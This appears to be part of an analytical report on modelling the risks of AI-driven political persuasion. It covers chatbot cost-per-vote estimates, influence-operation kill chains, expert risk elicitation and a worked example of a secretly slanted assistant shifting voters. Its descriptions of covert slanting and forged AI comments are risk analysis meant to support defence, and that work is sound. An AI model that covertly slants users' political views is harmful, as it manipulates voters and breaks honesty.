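In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues combine the number of people a chatbot reaches with how well it persuades them to estimate the cost of persuading a voter. They estimate $48 to $74 for a chatbot and $100 for campaign adverts, but which is cheaper depends heavily on one assumption.

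### The cost of one persuaded voter

The researchers began by measuring how well each method persuades people who are already paying attention. In December 2024, 5,198 paid volunteers took part in an experiment about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Some talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued in favour. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher's video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

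A second experiment in March 2025 involved 5,267 people, a newer model and real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot was slightly more persuasive than the advert when arguing against a higher minimum wage (12.5 percentage points versus 9.7), but less persuasive on which toilets transgender people may use (6.0 versus 9.8). Across all three subjects, the chatbot and the adverts showed no clear difference in the share of people persuaded.

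To measure the cost of exposure, the researchers advertised conversations with a chatbot on Meta's platforms, first offering no payment and then offering $1 (the Facebook test mentioned earlier). They also priced conversations on Prolific, which cost $2.39 each. If a Prolific conversation raises support by a lasting 5 percentage points, gaining one vote takes 20 conversations and costs about $48.

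| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect, in points | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta adverts | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, users from Meta adverts paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, users from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The $53 cost is based on everyone who typed at least one message. It would be about $73 if based only on people who typed two or more. In 59% of the conversations that the paid advert produced, the user typed nothing.

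Chen, Kalla and colleagues concluded that chatbots might be cheaper per vote but were much harder to use at scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the US, enough to yield 5,500 votes. Showing the paid Meta advert for the chatbot to 130 million adults would yield about 57,000 votes, compared with 21,000 from a month of YouTube adverts. The chatbot total is higher, so the conclusion about scale depends on doubting that a campaign could repeat a small university test across half the adult population. The researchers suggest that 57,000 may be an upper limit, because people respond more readily to universities.

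### Which assumption decides the ranking?

The researchers measured the 5-point effect in people they had paid for their attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues assumed that, in a real campaign, adverts would retain only 1% of this effect and chatbots would retain all of it.

The 1% came from a survey of 12 academics and campaign professionals, who estimated how much of a video's effect would remain if people saw it as a YouTube advert. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%, and the researchers used the lowest. The next table applies the same rate to both methods.

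| Share of the laboratory effect that survives | Adverts, cost per vote | Chatbots, cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80 to $120 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |

The published comparison takes the cost of adverts from the top row and the cost of chatbots from the bottom row. Within any row, chatbots cost about 50 to 70 times as much as adverts. If chatbots keep their full effect, they are cheaper only when adverts keep less than about 2% of theirs.

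Some difference in treatment is reasonable, because a person who types replies is clearly paying attention and a YouTube viewer may be looking elsewhere, but a hundredfold difference is hard to justify. The researchers describe the calculation as a bounding exercise and acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. Their choices make AI look as threatening as the evidence allows, which suits an argument that the threat is limited, but the dollar figures are not best estimates of what each method costs.

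The price of adverts could also reverse the ranking. Campaign professionals put it at $50 per 1,000 views during the 2024 election, while Google's data suggested $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, adverts would cost $5 to $16 per vote, even if only 1% of their effect survived.

Improvements in the models matter less than how much of their effect survives outside the laboratory. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, newer chatbots moved support for the college fees policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advert. If their lasting effect is also one and a half times as large, the cost per vote falls by a third, to between $32 and $49. In the paper's second experiment, the most persuasive model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, moved opinions by 18.7 points and the least persuasive, Grok 4, by 11.8. Choosing the better model therefore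 changes the result by a factor of 1.6, while the experts' estimates of how much of the effect survives differ by a factor of 60.

### Following an operation stage by stage

Dividing an operation into stages can show where someone could stop it, which a cost per vote doesn't. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) divide covert propaganda into four stages: someone has to build a suitable model, the propagandist has to get access to it, the content has to reach people, and it has to affect them. They borrow the idea of a "kill chain", in which a defender can stop an attack by breaking any link. For example, a developer might close the propagandist's account, or a social media platform might remove the fake profiles.

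This kind of threat model is good for finding gaps in defences. For example, anyone can download a capable open AI model, so defenders need to concentrate on the later stages. But the threat model doesn't include probabilities for its four stages, so defenders can't use it to estimate how much risk remains after a defence is in place.

At the last stage, an influence operation can also succeed without getting anyone to adopt a particular belief. Goldstein and colleagues point out that some operations try to distract people from a subject, and others damage trust in information generally. A threat model that counts only changed beliefs would classify both as failures.

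Researchers have since quantified single stages, such as writing posts. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) used reports of wages and quotas at Russian propaganda operations to estimate that a human-written post costs $0.44 on average, within a range of $0.06 to $1.91. An AI draft costs about a cent, but someone usually has to check it.

AI saves money when α is greater than 1/*p*, where α is the number of drafts a person can review in the time it takes to write one post, and *p* is the share of drafts that are usable. This ignores the small cost of running the model. If α is 4, for example, AI saves money when more than a quarter of the drafts are usable. A highly reliable model could cut writing costs by up to 70%.

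That saving applies only to writing, which for some operations costs less than maintaining fake accounts or finding an audience. If writing takes up 20% of the budget, cutting its cost by 70% reduces the total by 14%. The calculation also doesn't show whether anyone reads the posts.

In the *IO Factory* simulation described earlier, Olejnik and colleagues recorded exposure and belief change separately. The simulated campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by the same amount, with about 495,000 exposures for each topic. But 33.5% of the exposures about Russia changed a simulated user's opinion, compared with 29.3% of those about insects. These separate records show that a campaign can produce the same total shift through fewer, larger changes in opinion or through more, smaller ones.

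### Scenarios and expert estimates

For stages that nobody has measured, the usual alternative is to ask experts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure based on methods from the nuclear industry and finance. They object that AI companies' frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do and not for the risk it creates. Their procedure has six steps:

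1. Choose specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every necessary step succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these values for a world where attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose evidence, such as test scores, that could show how much a model helps.
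5. Have experts estimate how a given score would change each value.
6. Combine the estimates into a range of possible damage.

Suppose five groups each try twice a year to start a run on a bank with a forged scandal. If 2% of attempts succeed and each success causes $500 million in damage, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected loss triples to $300 million. Neither change looks dramatic alone, and a test of persuasive ability would measure only the change in the success rate.

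The experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity, then revise their answers in a structured discussion. Few people know both AI and a given threat well, so Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as additional estimators, after checking them against human experts.

They have tested the procedure mainly on cyber attacks. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), links the steps in a Bayesian network, so the outcome of one step can affect the chances of another. It also calculates how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty, which helps identify what to measure next.

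Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover harmful manipulation too, but the fourth step would be difficult. A test score is useful only if it tracks real-world success, and in the petition experiments the chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The experts would also have few past cases to draw on. Twelve specialists gave answers between 1% and 60% to a narrow question about one video, and their estimates for a manipulated bank run would probably vary even more.

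### Harms that make each other worse

Considering scenarios separately can miss the danger of several things going wrong at once. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as disinformation, cyber attacks, surveillance and unemployment, and that these harms will interact, making the total much worse than the sum of the parts. Bales also argues that the total could be large enough to permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential.

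For example, suppose a cyber attack that cuts off a city's electricity would do 10 units of damage on its own, and a false rumour that a neighbouring country is preparing to attack would do 5. If people hear the rumour during the power cut, they may panic or demand retaliation, and the damage might be 40. Modelling each event separately and adding the results would give only 15.

Bales claims only that the argument is plausible enough to investigate. It depends on the assumptions that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that AI agents don't pursue their goals without limit. The essay also concentrates on how things could go wrong and leaves out most ways AI might help, such as detecting disinformation. It therefore gives a reason to look for interactions, but doesn't estimate the probability of a catastrophe or the overall balance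 of harm and benefit.

Interactions between harms would be very hard to quantify. Ten kinds of harm form 45 pairs, each of which might interact strongly, weakly or not at all, and hardly any of these interactions have been measured. For manipulation, the argument is most useful as a check on other models. An estimate that relies on newspapers, courts and election officials to correct a falsehood should also account for what happens when another crisis has weakened them.

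### A worked example with 10 million voters

Suppose 10 million people are about to vote on a universal basic income. A company or campaign could use AI to try to influence them in two ways.

- **Covert:** two million voters use an assistant that its owner has secretly slanted. The eight-week field experiment found a shift of 1 percentage point, which would be 20,000 people.
- **Overt:** a campaign shows all 10 million an advert for a conversation with a chatbot, and 0.9% agree, as in the Facebook test. An open conversation in the same field experiment shifted votes by 21 points, so 90,000 conversations would move about 19,000 people.

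The 1-point figure is an average over all users of the slanted assistant, including the 40% who never encountered the subject. Multiplying it by an exposure rate would adjust for those people twice. The 21-point figure for the overt route covers only people who have the conversation, so it does need to be multiplied by an exposure rate.

The two totals are almost equal until the model includes persistence. A slanted assistant can keep slanting its answers until polling day, so its effect needs no further discount. If the overt conversations take place a month before the vote and 40% of their effect lasts, about 7,600 people remain persuaded. If a rival then uses the same method equally well but reaches half as many people, it cancels half of each effect, leaving the covert route with 10,000 people and the overt route with about 3,800.

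These totals still rest on single numbers. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Input | Starting value | Plausible range | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Covert** | | | |
| Users of the slanted assistant | 2 million | 1 to 4 million | 5,000 to 20,000 |
| Average shift, in points | 1 | −1.6 to 3.7 | −16,000 to 37,000 |
| Share that lasts until the vote | 100% | 60% to 100% | 6,000 to 10,000 |
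| Share left after opposition | 50% | 25% to 100% | 5,000 to 20,000 |
| **Overt** | | | |
| Share who agree to talk | 0.9% | 0.2% to 1.2% | 800 to 5,000 |
| Shift in the experiment, in points | 21 | 16.9 to 24.9 | 3,000 to 4,500 |
| Share of that shift that survives outside the experiment | 100% | 1% to 100% | 40 to 3,800 |
| Share that lasts until the vote | 40% | 14% to 100% | 1,300 to 9,500 |
| Share left after opposition | 50% | 25% to 100% | 1,900 to 7,600 |

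The ranges for the two shifts are the confidence intervals from Velez and colleagues. The 60% is the share of their chatbot's effect on opinions of social media that remained after three weeks, and it represents a scenario in which a company removes the slant three weeks before the vote. For the overt route, 14% is the share of an AI's effect that remained after about ten months, and 100% assumes the conversation happens on polling day. The low figure for how many people agree to talk comes from the text-message campaign mentioned earlier, and the high figure includes everyone who typed at least one message after seeing the paid Meta advert. The ranges for users and opposition are assumptions.

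For the covert route, the size of the shift matters most, because the data don't show whether the net effect on votes is positive. A larger field experiment would improve this estimate more than better user counts would. For the overt route, the conversion factor matters most. This is the share of the laboratory effect that remains in ordinary life. Its range of 1% to 100% covers the two values that Chen, Kalla and colleagues assumed for adverts and chatbots.

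Several inputs can also be wrong at once. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value for each input, multiplying the values and repeating the process thousands of times. If every doubling within an input's range is equally likely, the median result for the overt route is about 190 people, and 90% of results fall between about 15 and 2,500. The median is a twentieth of the earlier estimate of 3,800 because that estimate used the most favourable possible conversion factor. Variation in this factor accounts for about 70% of the spread in results (measured by the variance of the logarithm). Raising its lower limit from 1% to 14% would increase the median to about 700.

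Neither route includes people who hear the belief from a friend, though the spread formula given earlier could add them. Views on a basic income are also easier to change than views on a well-known candidate. 10,000 switched votes would decide the result only if the gap between the two sides were below 20,000 votes, or 0.2% of votes cast.

### A model for a few powerful targets

An average shift is of little use for the 20 potential targets in the earlier example, because 1 percentage point of 20 people is a fifth of a person. The threat model needs to represent each attempt separately, including the chance that one of them exposes the attacker.

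Suppose an attacker approaches 20 officials one at a time. Each has a 5% chance of giving way, as before, and a 10% chance of reporting the approach, which ends the operation. The chance that someone gives way before anyone reports the attacker is about 32%, compared with 64% if nobody reports.

| Chance of giving way | Chance of reporting | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 64% |
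| 5% | 10% | 32% |
| 10% | 10% | 49% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |

Reporting therefore matters as much as resistance to persuasion, but a persuasion experiment measures only resistance. A fuller model would also include how many officials must approve the decision, whether they rely on the same advisers, and how much damage it would do. Expert scenarios suit this problem better than voter surveys because the targets, procedures and safeguards are specific enough to describe.

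There is a little evidence on the first step, getting a reply. Goldstein and colleagues describe a field experiment in which researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote half of the emails and students wrote the rest. Legislators answered the AI's emails slightly less often on some topics, with no detectable difference on others. The experiment shows that an AI could already get officials' attention years ago, but answering a letter is routine work for legislators and doesn't require them to concede anything.

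An attacker could also mislead officials about what the public wants. In 2019, a Harvard medical student submitted AI-written comments to a public consultation in Idaho on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Volunteers later couldn't tell the comments from human ones. A model of this threat should estimate how many comments are forged and how much weight officials give them, even though no voter has changed their mind.

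### A model for slow drift

Gradual influence has no single conversation or decision to start the chain. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption. A better way to model gradual influence is as a running total that rises a little each month from new influence and falls a little as people forget.

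If *d* is the monthly push and *k* is the share of the accumulated shift that survives each month, the total eventually settles at *d*/(1 − *k*), as long as *k* is below 1. The table assumes a push of 0.1 points a month on a scale from 0 to 100, too small for any experiment described so far to detect.

| Share kept each month | Shift after one year | Shift after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
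| 95% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 1.2 | 12.0 |

The difference between keeping 95% and keeping everything is only 0.3 points after one year but 10 points after ten. A short trial could miss the push itself, and it would provide almost no evidence of whether people keep 95% or everything.

A realistic version would also let the push change over time. People might consult the assistant more as they come to trust it, the company might alter the assistant's slant, and users might notice the slant and leave. A model covering several assistants would need a separate term for each, because their slants could cancel out or reinforce each other. Researchers could estimate some of these quantities by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on an unslanted version for years.

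Without such a comparison, even a striking outcome is hard to interpret. Goldstein and colleagues mention the Soviet Union's 1980s campaign to spread the claim that the US government had created HIV. In a 2005 study, 27% of African Americans still believed this claim. This is evidence that a false belief can remain common for decades, but some people may have believed the claim for other reasons, including real abuses in American medicine. The figure therefore doesn't show how many people the campaign persuaded.

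### Checking a threat model against events

The best test of a threat model is to publish a prediction before anyone knows the result. The prediction should cover each step as well as the total, because errors in different steps can cancel out. For example, if a model doubles the real exposure and halves the real persuasion, its total will be correct even though both estimates are wrong.

Exposure is hard to predict, even for people who control the product. Velez and colleagues tested their hidden instruction on real conversations that participants had already had, and expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter basic income at least once, but only 60% did. An outside analyst with less information should use a wide range when estimating exposure.

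A field result can then improve the estimate of the conversion factor. Suppose an analyst initially thinks a slanted assistant is equally likely to have 1%, 14% or 60% of the effect of an open conversation. The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, so the covert effect would be about 0.004, 0.05 or 0.22 SD. The measured effect was 0.034 SD, with a standard error of 0.018 SD. Bayes' rule weights each option by how well it predicted this result, which changes the probabilities to about 27% for the 1% option, 73% for the 14% option and practically zero for the 60% option.

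One experiment has thus ruled out the highest estimate but can't reliably distinguish between the other two. The new probabilities apply only to brief, covert remarks about a basic income, not to open conversations or shopping advice. Each kind of influence needs its own conversion factor, and further field experiments would show how much these factors differ.

After a model's release, a company can check the inputs that it sees directly, such as the number of users and how often they bring up politics. In the field experiment, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterm elections. If that share rose to 7% before a later election, the company would need to raise its exposure estimate tenfold. Audits like those described earlier could reveal a new slant, and small randomised comparisons could show whether it changes opinions. It helps to decide in advance which changes would lead to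 a new assessment.

Waiting to see whether the final harm occurs is a poor way to test a threat model. The chance of a decade without a disaster is 90% if the annual risk is 1%, and still 60% if the annual risk is 5%. Such a decade would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower risk, so most of the checking has to happen at the earlier steps in the model.

### Are rough numbers worse than none?

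One objection is that a precise-looking figure can mislead people more than admitting ignorance would. "About 3,800 voters" sounds like a measurement, even if it comes from multiplying several guesses. Readers may remember the number and forget the assumptions, and someone who wants a particular answer can choose assumptions that produce it.

The cost estimates for chatbots show that this can happen. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports the journal version of the study and repeats its comparison of $48 to $75 for chatbots with $100 for adverts. The article doesn't mention that adverts keep only 1% of their laboratory effect in the calculation, while chatbots keep all of it. A reader could easily conclude that researchers had found chatbots to be cheaper.

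Murray and colleagues reply that risk estimates in words are harder to check than numerical ones. Almost any outcome fits a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase a risk, but if an assessment predicts ten times the damage and nothing changes, people can see that it was wrong and look for the faulty step. Numbers also make it possible to set a limit on acceptable risk. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

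The reply is convincing for inputs that someone can observe, such as how many people agree to talk to a chatbot. A verbal judgement that the risk is "low" depends on the same inputs but leaves them unstated, so nobody can correct them. Publishing the numbers made it possible to find the assumption behind the $100. The reply is weaker for the probability of a rare catastrophe, because events may never show that the estimate was wrong. Regulators can enforce a numerical limit in aviation because engineers have tested components and studied accidents for decades, but AI manipulation has no comparable record.

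A compromise is to give numbers only as precisely as the evidence allows. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that uses broad bands spanning orders of magnitude instead of exact probabilities. For the overt campaign in the worked example, an estimate in that style would be "probably between tens and a few thousand voters", with a warning that the conversion factor is mostly a guess. This is enough to show that the campaign could decide only a very close vote, but it is too imprecise to use for choosing between two similar models.
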